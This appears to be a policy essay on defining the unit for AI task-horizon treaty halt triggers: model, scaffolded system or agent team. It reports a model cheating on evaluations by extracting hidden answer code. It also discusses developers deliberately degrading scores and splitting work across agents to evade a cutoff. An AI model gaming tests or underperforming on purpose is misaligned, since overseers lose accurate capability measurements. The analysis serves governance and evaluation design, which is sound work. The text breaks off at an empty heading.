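# Whether AI task-horizon treaty triggers should measure models, scaffolded systems or agent teams

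## Task horizons, halt triggers and the three candidate units

A task horizon measures an AI's ability by how long tasks take people. An AI with a task horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and is now a common way to track how fast AI is improving. Because it is a single number in a familiar unit, it could also be used in an international agreement. States worried about losing control of AI could agree to halt specified kinds of AI training once the task horizon passed a set length.

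Such an agreement would have to specify what to measure the horizon of. An AI product is built around a trained network, called the model. Other software lets the model use a computer, and a company can put many copies to work on one job. The model's horizon changes with the software, and a group of copies may manage work that one copy cannot. The same cutoff could therefore take effect early, late or never, depending on what the agreement requires inspectors to test.

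### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, using 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. One task of about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a program that does it. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for simulating trades thirty times faster.

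Skilled professionals then did the tasks while being timed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. The researchers collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human timing. AI agents attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers scored every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, they set the pass mark at human performance.

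AI agents fail more often as tasks get longer, and the last step turns that decline into a number. For each agent the researchers fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. With logarithms to base 2 it reads:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, p(t) is the probability that the agent succeeds, h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p(t) is one half. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by exp(b).

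METR's August 2025 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 can serve as a worked example. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, relayed them as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points are enough to determine the curve. In minutes, h is 137 and p(25) is 0.8. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so b(log₂ 137 − log₂ 25) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. The difference between the base-2 logarithms is 2.454, so b is about 0.565. Each doubling of task length therefore divided GPT-5's odds of success by about 1.76.

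| Length of task for a skilled human | GPT-5's chance of success on this curve |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 36% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 24 hours | 13% |

Success rates decline gently as tasks get longer. An agent with a horizon of just over two hours still had about a one-in-four chance of completing a full day's work, while the same curve gives 99% success only on tasks of about half a minute. (METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them well would take many more very short tasks.) A treaty cutoff of "ten hours" therefore means little without a success rate.

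A system's success rate can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A system whose horizon is just below a cutoff may well succeed every time on some tasks longer than the cutoff.

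### What the current figures measure

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to early 2025, and a simple extrapolation of that trend had models reaching a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, models would go from 27 hours to 167 in less than ten months.

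These hours measure how difficult a task is, not how long an AI can run. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a 27-hour task in one afternoon. An agent that runs for a week has not shown a one-week horizon, because it may have spent that time on a task that a person would finish in a morning. A clause about "AI systems able to operate autonomously for 24 hours" would therefore regulate running time rather than task horizon.

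Time horizons also depend on the kind of task. METR's November update added open-ended work to its tests. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful, and that models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 27-hour figure applies to work that a computer can check. A treaty would therefore need to name its task suite as well as its number of hours. It would also need to replace the suite as models outgrow it, since METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable on the older suite.

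ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical variation between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. Forecasters mainly need the trend, which is robust, but a treaty cutoff depends on the level. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress, so two honest laboratories could disagree by that much about when a halt should start.

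Some of this spread depends on which people are timed. On a small set of METR's own software problems, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR times people who are skilled but new to the project, and advises readers to think of a new hire or a freelancer. A treaty could adopt that convention or another, but it would have to specify one, because a factor of 18 is larger than any other in this calculation.

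Equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Outside that range the relation was close to linear, so the finding matters less for a cutoff of many hours than for comparisons among early models.

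### Model, scaffolded system and agent team

Published horizons are usually reported under the name of a model. For example, AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode with the METR researcher David Rein, discusses METR's estimate that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. But METR could not have tested the model alone, because a language model only takes in and puts out text. It cannot open a file or run a program until other software carries out what it writes and returns the result.

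A scaffold, or harness, is software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Kwa and colleagues define their AI agents as a model plus a scaffold, but in their headline figure they plot each agent's horizon against the model's release date and leave out the scaffold.

Every horizon METR publishes is the result of a model, a scaffold and a budget together, and staff make some effort to find a combination that works. By METR's own account, they first try a new model on a small development set of tasks. While doing so, they choose a scaffold, which may be one of METR's usual ones or a commercial coding product, and adjust it to remove spurious failures. They then run the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger test set, with limits on time and on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Afterwards they look for runs in which the agent cheated and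 check whether the token limit was high enough. In February 2026 METR also published horizons measured with two commercial scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the three units a treaty could measure. A developer has trained a model, M, and a customer wants a large accounting program rewritten in a newer programming language. The job would take one skilled engineer 100 hours. The parts of the program depend on one another, so the job counts as a single task under METR's rule against adding up work that anyone could trivially split.

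The model is M's weights, the numbers that training produced. If someone gives M one file of the old program, M returns a translation of that file and stops. A scaffolded system is M inside one particular scaffold, with stated settings and a stated token budget. In a plain scaffold, which lets M read files and run commands, the measured horizon is 30 hours. In a second scaffold, which makes M repeat failed tests and keep notes on what it has tried, the horizon is 45 hours with the same weights.

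An agent team is several agents, built on the same model or different ones, that divide the work towards one goal. Here one copy of M reads the whole program and plans the work. Twenty more each rewrite a part, and another joins the parts and sends faulty ones back. Testers could put the whole team through a task suite as if it were one agent and fit the same curve. Suppose the team's horizon is 120 hours.

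Suppose a treaty sets the cutoff at 40 hours. If the unit is the agent team, the developer has passed it. If the unit is the scaffolded system, M has passed it in one scaffold but not the other, and the treaty must specify whether one is enough. If the unit is the model, the parties first need a rule for turning 30 hours and 45 hours into a single horizon for M. They could use one fixed scaffold for all tests, or take the best result anyone obtains.

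The formula does not help with this choice, because its two parameters, h and b, describe whatever made the attempts, and the fit works the same way whether that was one copy of a model or fifty. The unit has to be chosen based on the purpose of the agreement and facts about how AI systems behave.

### What a trigger does in a halt agreement

A trigger is a measured condition that, once met, obliges the parties to an agreement to act. In a halt agreement, they must stop specified training, and some proposals would also stop deployment. A numeric trigger lets governments argue over the danger in advance, when they set the number, so they do not have to reopen the argument when a rival builds a new system. But every later dispute then becomes a dispute about the measurement. A government that wanted its companies to continue would have good reason to question the tasks, the human completion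 times or the scaffold, and it could also question the unit if the agreement were vague about it.

The unit also affects who has to stop. Suppose M passes the cutoff only inside a scaffold written by a small software firm. The firm trains nothing, so a halt on training would fall on M's developer, which may never have seen the scaffold. If a team uses models from several developers, a clause would have to name one or all of those developers.

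A trigger also needs someone with a duty to test. METR's published record is no substitute for this, and METR does not offer it as one. On its page, METR warns readers not to treat the record as a complete account of the most capable models, and lists several prominent models that had no published horizon. One evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. If the frontier task horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by nearly a tenth in two weeks. That lag is tolerable, but a model that nobody submits for testing leaves a much bigger gap.

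The closest published proposal is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) puts forward after reviewing earlier drafts. Its first filter is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers above a threshold would have to submit to audits of their models, security and governance. AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test advanced AI, would set and revise the threshold. These institutes or other public bodies would examine models during development, with access to their inner workings. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the treaty's member states would have to ensure that its development paused.

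So the proposed halt is conditional on expert judgement. The institutes must be convinced that the risk is acceptable, and the treaty specifies no test result that would settle this. A horizon cutoff could be added without much rewriting, since Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes add other metrics to the compute threshold. Their treaty refers throughout to auditing models, and it does not cover a model that passes its audit alone and is then deployed in a team.

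None of the drafts in their review, which covers proposals from 2023 to early 2025, sets a numeric horizon cutoff. Most set compute thresholds, from 10²¹ FLOP in a draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil to 10²⁵ in one by the campaign group PauseAI. The draft by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues uses levels of risk described in words. PauseAI's draft comes closest to a capability trigger because it also covers models that their developers expect to exceed GPT-4, a 2023 model, though PauseAI concedes that such a rule may be hard to enforce. The drafts lack a horizon cutoff partly because METR introduced its measure only in March 2025. A later draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, also relies on compute limits. Since there is no existing text to interpret, the choice between models, scaffolded systems and teams is a question of how to design a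 possible clause.

In the review, Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A horizon trigger relies on the first inference, because it lets training continue as long as the measured horizon stays below the cutoff. The reliability of that inference depends on how closely the setups the testers tried match what people can build.

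There is some reason to doubt the match. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the most capable model METR had measured at the start of 2026 had a horizon of about five hours, and that its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours. Yet by then AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Cotra estimates that such jobs would take a person many weeks or months. The results were imperfect and the jobs were unusually well specified, but they exceeded what a naive reading of the measured horizons would have suggested.

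Under a clause that tests agents one at a time, a developer could keep every agent below the cutoff and still complete work the parties meant to prevent, by dividing a much longer job among many agents. Doing so would not trigger the halt or break any rule.

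## The case for measuring the model

A halt on training restrains the companies that train AI models, which is a reason to base the trigger on the models they make. If a model's horizon exceeds the treaty's threshold, the company that developed it must stop training.

Weights also last longer than scaffolds. A frontier training run is expensive, and it produces a file that anyone with a copy and enough chips can run for years. A scaffold is ordinary software that a few programmers can rewrite in a week, so a finding about one scaffolded system may soon be out of date. Whoever holds the weights can also discard the scaffold that came with them. If inspectors tested only the product as sold, M's developer could ship M in the plain scaffold, pass at 30 hours, and leave customers to build the scaffold that gets it to 45 hours.

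Inspectors would also have few model developers to check, whereas anyone with access to a model can write a scaffold. The experts who drafted the European Union's safety code for advanced models assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

### Models in existing law

Lawmakers have mostly focused on models too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and finds that they converge on duties for the developers of frontier models. Nearly all require security measures, such as protecting model weights from theft. A treaty that measured models could borrow definitions from these laws, though the definition of "model" varies by jurisdiction.

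The EU's AI Act separates models from systems for legal certainty, according to Future of Life Institute's *Recital 97*, a copy of one of the Act's explanatory notes. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. It becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. On this basis, the European Commission advises that an AI agent will typically be a system containing a general-purpose model. M alone is therefore a model under the Act, and M in a scaffold is a system. The model rules still apply after someone builds the model into a system, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, so a developer cannot escape them by adding a scaffold.

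These rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026 by demanding information, access or a recall. But the Act's definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A halt on training has to cover those models, so a treaty could not copy the definition unchanged.

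The Act leaves the details of testing to a voluntary code, which companies can follow to show that they comply. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that its safety chapter concerns providers of models "and not AI systems", but it also requires those providers to consider the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs. Under its glossary, versions with access to different tools count as versions of one model, and the risks from all of them are assessed together.

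The code's appendix on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full abilities, requires testers to use state-of-the-art methods, which may include adapting the scaffold, the tools and the computing power. Testers must at least match what the relevant misusers could achieve. They must also match the model's expected use, for example with an equivalent scaffold, based on planned products and known products that use similar models. The code thus attaches the duty to the model and has testers use scaffolds to measure it.

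California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, draws the line differently. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer, but writing a scaffold does not add to it.

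SB 53 also applies earlier than the EU definition. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, and large developers must assess the risks of using their models internally. But the statute defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a machine-based system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". The EU defines an AI *system* in almost the same words, so California's definition, read literally, could cover M together with its scaffold. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) found that definitions of "model" are generally sparse and that many derive from definitions of "system". Treaty drafters who want to measure the model would do better to refer to the weights, which SB 53 defines separately as numerical parameters adjusted through training.

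*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that California is now implementing SB 53 and that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The first recommendations on updating SB 53's definitions are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Under the statute, officials must consider whether developers can tell before training that a model will be covered, and whether outsiders can check this. A task-horizon trigger does badly on the first criterion because nobody can measure a model's horizon before the model is trained.

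### A horizon for something that cannot act

The main objection to measuring the model is that a bare model has no task horizon, since it cannot act without a scaffold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) makes the related argument that the AI Act's choice of the word "model" is becoming a liability as systems and agents become significant sources of risk.

Defenders of the model can reply that a model's horizon is the longest one it reaches in any suitable scaffold:

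H(M) = max over S of h(M, S, B)

Here S is a scaffold from a class that the parties have agreed, B is the budget for one attempt at a task, and h(M, S, B) is the 50% horizon that M reaches in scaffold S on that budget. H(M), the best-scaffold horizon, is the maximum over every scaffold in the class, so changing scaffolds does not change it. In that sense, it belongs to the weights. The EU code's glossary similarly describes elicitation as a way to measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained".

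The formula works only if the class of scaffolds has limits. A scaffold could contain stored answers to the test tasks, or pass all the work to a stronger model, and M would get credit for abilities it lacks. The parties would have to exclude both, along with help from people. They would also have to decide whether a scaffold may run several copies of M at once. If it may, the 120-hour team from the earlier example falls within the class, and H(M) is at least 120 hours instead of 45.

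The budget matters just as much, because a scaffold can use it for repeated attempts. On the GPT-5 curve worked out earlier, one attempt at a 24-hour task succeeds about 13% of the time. If five attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about half the time (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). A scaffold that made five attempts and could recognize a successful one would then raise the 50% horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 24 hours. The real gain would be smaller, since GPT-5 failed some tasks on every attempt. Developers already report results of this kind. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) mentions weapons-related tests scored as pass@5, which counts a task as passed if at least one of five attempts succeeds.

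### Why tests give only a lower bound

Suppose the parties have fixed the class of scaffolds and the budget, and inspectors have tested M in two scaffolds, with results of 30 and 45 hours. The maximum, H(M), is therefore at least 45 hours. A third result of 38 hours would leave that bound unchanged, while a fourth of 52 would raise it to 52. No result can lower the bound, and inspectors can't rule out a higher result from the next scaffold, because the class contains more programs than anyone could test.

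Inspectors can therefore show that a model has crossed a cutoff, but testing alone cannot show that it has not. Under a halt trigger, inspectors must show that the model is still below the cutoff every time a developer is allowed to continue. If several skilled groups work on M's scaffold for months and their results level off, that is good evidence that the maximum is near, though a new idea could still produce a better scaffold.

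The lower bound also gives a developer that wants to keep training a reason to stop searching for better scaffolds early, because trying one scaffold will usually produce a shorter reported horizon than trying twenty. This is an argument for having outsiders do the search. The EU code generally requires independent external evaluators as well as internal ones, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or no qualified evaluator can be found.

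A wide search across scaffolds can overstate a model's horizon. Suppose M's true horizon is 36 hours in each of ten scaffolds, and each measurement has an independent error of typically 20%. The highest of the ten results will average about 49 hours, so M will appear to have crossed a 40-hour cutoff. Inspectors can guard against this by rerunning the winning scaffold on fresh tasks and counting only the second result.

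### When a model crosses the cutoff after passing

Testing can miss a model's maximum time horizon, so a model may pass and later cross the cutoff without further training. Suppose the cutoff is 40 hours and inspectors' best result for a new model, N, is 36 hours in January. N passes, and its developer releases it. In June a small software firm publishes a scaffold in which N reaches 44 hours with the same weights.

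Whether N's horizon rose in June depends on how the treaty defines the class of scaffolds. If the class covers only scaffolds that exist on the day of the test, H(N) rose when the firm published its work. If it covers every scaffold that someone could write, H(N) was already at least 44 hours in January, the inspectors missed it, and the developer spent five months over the cutoff without knowing it. A workable clause would have to start the duty to halt when inspectors establish the crossing, since a developer cannot act on a measurement that nobody has made.

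While training continues, a late crossing may make little difference to the date of a halt. At 3.6 months per doubling, the frontier goes from 36 hours to 40 in a little over two weeks, so some newer model will probably cross first. The problem is greater once a halt is in force, because programmers keep improving scaffolds after training stops, and models that were just under the cutoff may cross it one after another. If the treaty halts only training, these crossings trigger no further obligations, and AI systems keep getting more capable. If it also halts deployment, customers could lose models that inspectors had cleared and that their businesses relied on.

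SB 53's routine reports would not catch N's crossing. A developer must publish a new report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, and a scaffold built by a third party is neither. The developer would have to report serious incidents, but by then the harm may have happened. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Such testing could fill the gap, but the recommendations were not law as of November 2026.

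Under the EU code, a provider must update its report to regulators if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. The code's examples include access to more tools, more computing power per task and new uses in AI systems. For its most capable models, the provider must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model's abilities and the resources it can draw on are unchanged, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model is similar to one already judged safe. The first exception is a problem because a provider that had not looked for better scaffolds could believe in good faith that nothing had changed.

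### Safety margins and retests

The parties could allow for later gains by acting before the measured horizon reaches the cutoff. The EU code requires a safety margin for incomplete elicitation and improvements after the test, though it doesn't specify how large. With a 40-hour cutoff and a safety factor of 1.5, the halt would begin at a measured horizon of 26.7 hours. Public models have already reached 27 hours, so the halt would begin immediately.

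At the current rate of progress, a margin of 1.5 brings the halt forward by about two months, and a margin of 2 by 3.6 months. If the margin proves unnecessary, the parties will have given up models that would have stayed under the cutoff. The right margin depends on how much scaffolds add to a fixed model, which varies a good deal between measurements. A government that wants to keep training is likely to argue for a small margin.

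Any fixed margin also eventually becomes too small if scaffolds keep improving. With scheduled retests, the margin has to cover only the gains between tests. If better scaffolds double a fixed model's horizon every d months and inspectors retest every T months, the margin must be at least a factor of 2^(T/d). The table uses an illustrative d of 12 months and a cutoff of 40 hours.

| Time between tests | Margin needed | Measured horizon that starts the halt | How much earlier the halt begins | Tests per model per year |
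|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 37.8 hours | 9 days | 12 |
| 3 months | 1.19 | 33.6 hours | 27 days | 4 |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 28.3 hours | 1.8 months | 2 |
| 12 months | 2.00 | 20 hours | 3.6 months | 1 |

These margins assume that inspectors find the best scaffold available on the day of each test. They would need a further allowance for scaffolds they miss and for gains made during testing.

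Frequent testing takes a lot of staff time and computing power. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, about a calendar month, so monthly retests would mean testing every model continuously. If 15 developers each had three models in use, testing each model twice a year would mean 90 tests. At 20 business days each, they would take 1,800 team-days, enough to keep seven teams busy all year. Each team would also need computing power for long runs and repeats, and people who can write new scaffolds, since rerunning January's scaffold in June would mostly reproduce January's result.

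Developers would face a different problem, because a pass would be valid only until the next test. Those that keep the weights on their own servers could respond to a failed retest by withdrawing the model or restricting its tools. A developer that publishes its weights could do neither, and a retest could only confirm that copies outside its control have crossed the cutoff. The margin is then the only protection, so a treaty might set a wider one for published weights. That would require open-weight developers to stop at a shorter horizon than their competitors, and some governments would certainly object.

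## The case for measuring a model inside a specified scaffold

A treaty could end the search for ever better scaffolds by naming one. The cutoff would then apply to a model running with specified software, tools and budget. For example, it could be 40 hours in version 3 of a published scaffold, with 16 million tokens for each attempt at a task. Inspectors would measure h(M, S, B) with S and B fixed. Apart from measurement error, one round of tests would show whether a model is above or below the cutoff, and nobody would have to show that no other scaffold does better.

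This option also fits how agents work. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of research on AI agents, that performance depends on the model and harness together. They divide the harness into six parts: what the model observes, what stays in its working context, the loop that runs it, the actions open to it, the records it keeps and the checks on its work. Changing any of these can change the success rate, and a treaty clause that names only the model leaves all six unspecified.

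### Repeating a rival's test

A halt agreement would bind governments that distrust each other. If one state's inspectors report a horizon of 44 hours for another state's model, the second state will want to run the test itself. It can do so if the scaffold is published and both sides have the model and the tasks. A search for the best scaffold is much harder to repeat, because a second team could work just as hard and find different scaffolds.

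Two teams that measure honestly should also get similar results. Both use the same recorded human completion times, so the large uncertainty about those times doesn't contribute to the difference between their results, leaving only chance variation between runs. GPT-5 had mixed results on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so suppose a suite has 60 tasks near the agent's horizon and the agent succeeds half the time on 20 of them. If each team runs every task six times, as METR does, the standard deviation of its overall success rate is √(20 × 0.25 / 6) / 60, or 1.5 percentage points. The two teams' rates would typically differ by about 2 points. On GPT-5's curve, doubling the task length near the horizon lowers the success rate by 14 points, so the two horizons would differ by about 11%. With only 15 tasks near the horizon, the typical difference would be about 24%.

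To get this agreement, the parties have to specify much more than the scaffold's name. When METR (2026) ran the commercial scaffolds Claude Code and Codex, staff added messages showing the agent how many tokens it had left, and they added retries for requests that timed out. They also found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks.

The rules must also specify which version of a system's work counts. In *SciExam for ENSO*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve agent systems six hours each to build a statistical model of the El Niño climate cycle, then compared the results with a published model. Six systems beat the published model with their final versions. Eight would have beaten it if the researchers had counted the best version each system saved during the run.

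How evaluators score cheating can matter more than either. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in its simple ReAct scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Under a 40-hour cutoff, training could continue under the first rule but would have to halt under the other two. METR considered none of these figures robust. It also believes that the scaffold's prompts affect how often a model cheats, so a treaty would have to specify their wording.

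Drafters would also have to choose a unit for the budget. Zhang and colleagues limited time, excluding waits caused by the model's provider. METR limited tokens in its scaffold comparison, allowing 8 million per attempt for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Faster chips let an agent do more within a time limit, which could raise its horizon with no change to the model or scaffold. A token limit avoids this, so it suits a treaty better.

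### One scaffold for all, or each developer's own

The parties could put every model in one reference scaffold or test each model in its developer's own product. A reference scaffold makes results comparable between developers, and it can be simple. ReAct, for example, is a loop in which the agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold for research on programming agents, has about 100 lines of code and a single tool, the command line. Inspectors from any country could read all of it and confirm that it contains no stored answers.

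A product scaffold is closer to what customers use, and a developer can hardly complain that its own software put its model at a disadvantage. But outsiders may be unable to inspect it. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compared the source code of eleven scaffolds, but used a circulated copy for Claude Code. An earlier study left Claude Code out because Anthropic had not published the source. A government that tested a rival's model this way would be relying on a program it could not read, written by the company under test.

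Coding products such as Codex also suit tasks where a person usually checks on the agent along the way, whereas METR's tasks give it no human help. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended a run by offering further help, even though there was no user to reply.

Some developers have no product of their own to submit. Zhang and colleagues ran Claude, GPT and Gemini models in their makers' scaffolds and ran all the others in Claude Code. A treaty that copied this rule would make some Chinese developers' results depend on an American competitor's software. This doesn't necessarily lead to low scores. The Chinese model Kimi K3 came second of the twelve in Claude Code, ahead of every GPT model in Codex.

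A testing body can report a model's results in both a reference scaffold and the developer's own. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical forum post, urges METR to do this, arguing that general scaffolds miss gains from commercial ones. The proposal is sound, although the post wrongly claims that METR never tests in Claude Code or Codex. METR had been trying Claude Code since April 2025. For the hypothetical model M, inspectors would publish a time horizon of 30 hours in the reference scaffold and 45 hours in the developer's own.

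The treaty must still specify which result triggers the halt. If either is enough, M's developer has a reason to ship a weaker product. If only the reference result counts, the product result can serve as a warning. The parties could agree that a technical body must review the reference scaffold when the two results differ by more than a set ratio, such as 1.5.

### What testers and laboratories commit to

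No current testing commitment provides a ready-made reference scaffold. METR chooses a scaffold for each model to give each a fair chance, but two teams following the same procedure could choose different scaffolds. METR also changed its usual pair of scaffolds when it moved to new testing software, replacing Modular with ReAct, a similar scaffold.

The main sections of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, set no rule on scaffolds. The company says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. A model reaches the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. The cost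 limit works like a budget, but the policy leaves the choice of software to the company.

Anthropic's earlier policy was closer to a horizon trigger. Its autonomy benchmark used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, according to the company's own history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having a model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers, but it judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated capabilities to be low. Under a written specification, these omissions would have been breaches of the test protocol that an inspector could check for.

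OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also leaves room for judgement. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post on the second version, the company treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a frontier model's capabilities as a lower bound. In August 2026 OpenAI applied the framework to its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities.

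A company can act on a doubt of this kind because it makes the decision itself. Governments would find it harder to agree on whose doubts should count. Anthropic concedes that under its flexible approach, different actors may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. A specified test removes some of that disagreement, but it misses whatever the specification leaves out.

### When the scaffold ages

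A scaffold that is good when the parties sign may be poor two years later. Barbaste and colleagues compared eight scaffolds in April and July 2026 and substantially revised three of their earlier general findings. In those three months Codex had copied Claude Code's vocabulary for hooks, which let users run their own code at set points, and could import Claude Code sessions. If better scaffolds doubled a fixed model's horizon every 12 months, a reference scaffold frozen for two years would understate the model's horizon with the best scaffolds by a factor of four. A 40-hour cutoff would then permit models that reach 160 hours with those scaffolds.

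Simple scaffolds may age more slowly than this. Mini-SWE-agent's reported scores on a standard software-repair test are in the same range as those of scaffolds about a thousand times larger, although the scores come from the developers and involve different models and dates. Guo and colleagues also describe a trend towards training models to handle planning, tool use and error recovery themselves. As models take over this work from scaffolds, using a simple scaffold sacrifices less performance.

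The usual remedy is to let a technical body update the scaffold, which looks technically manageable. Barbaste and colleagues describe a system that improves scaffolds automatically. It started from a scaffold with only a command line, and the resulting scaffold also worked with other families of models. A technical body could use such a system to find candidates and publish the best one.

The politics of updating the scaffold would be harder. If a new reference scaffold raises measured horizons by 20%, a model at 35 hours moves to 42 and its developer must stop, though neither the model nor the treaty's cutoff has changed. Its government will probably oppose the update or ask to raise the cutoff to 48 hours. Raising the cutoff would defeat the purpose of the update, because the model can do more than the old test showed. Updates would therefore need a fixed schedule and a voting rule that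 prevents any single party from blocking them, which together would make the scaffold's ageing manageable.

### When a model suits its maker's scaffold

Developers increasingly build models and scaffolds together. METR notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimized their coding products for their own models, so testing in a neutral scaffold may understate what those models can do. Even general scaffolds suit some models better than others. In preliminary measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe, a more elaborate scaffold that compares several possible actions before each step.

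Lowering the cutoff does not solve this. Suppose a second model, Q, reaches 25 hours in the reference scaffold and 60 in its developer's own, while M reaches 30 and 45. If the parties lower the reference cutoff to 28 hours to allow for what better scaffolds add, M's developer must stop and Q's may continue, although Q can do longer tasks in practice.

Two changes would make the test fairer. Inspectors could run each model in a small set of reference scaffolds and use the best result, after confirming it on fresh tasks. They could also let a developer translate the scaffold's tools into the format its model knows, as long as it published the changes. How much unfairness would remain is uncertain. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex, but its researcher doubted that using it in Codex would more than double the horizon. At the current pace, horizons double in 3.6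 months, so a difference of that size would be large enough for a developer to dispute.

These changes assume that developers want their models to do well. But under a halt trigger, a developer benefits from a low score, so it might decline to adapt the scaffold or even train its model to handle the reference tools badly. The product result would expose a large gap only if the developer also sold a strong scaffold.

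### When a developer keeps its best scaffold private

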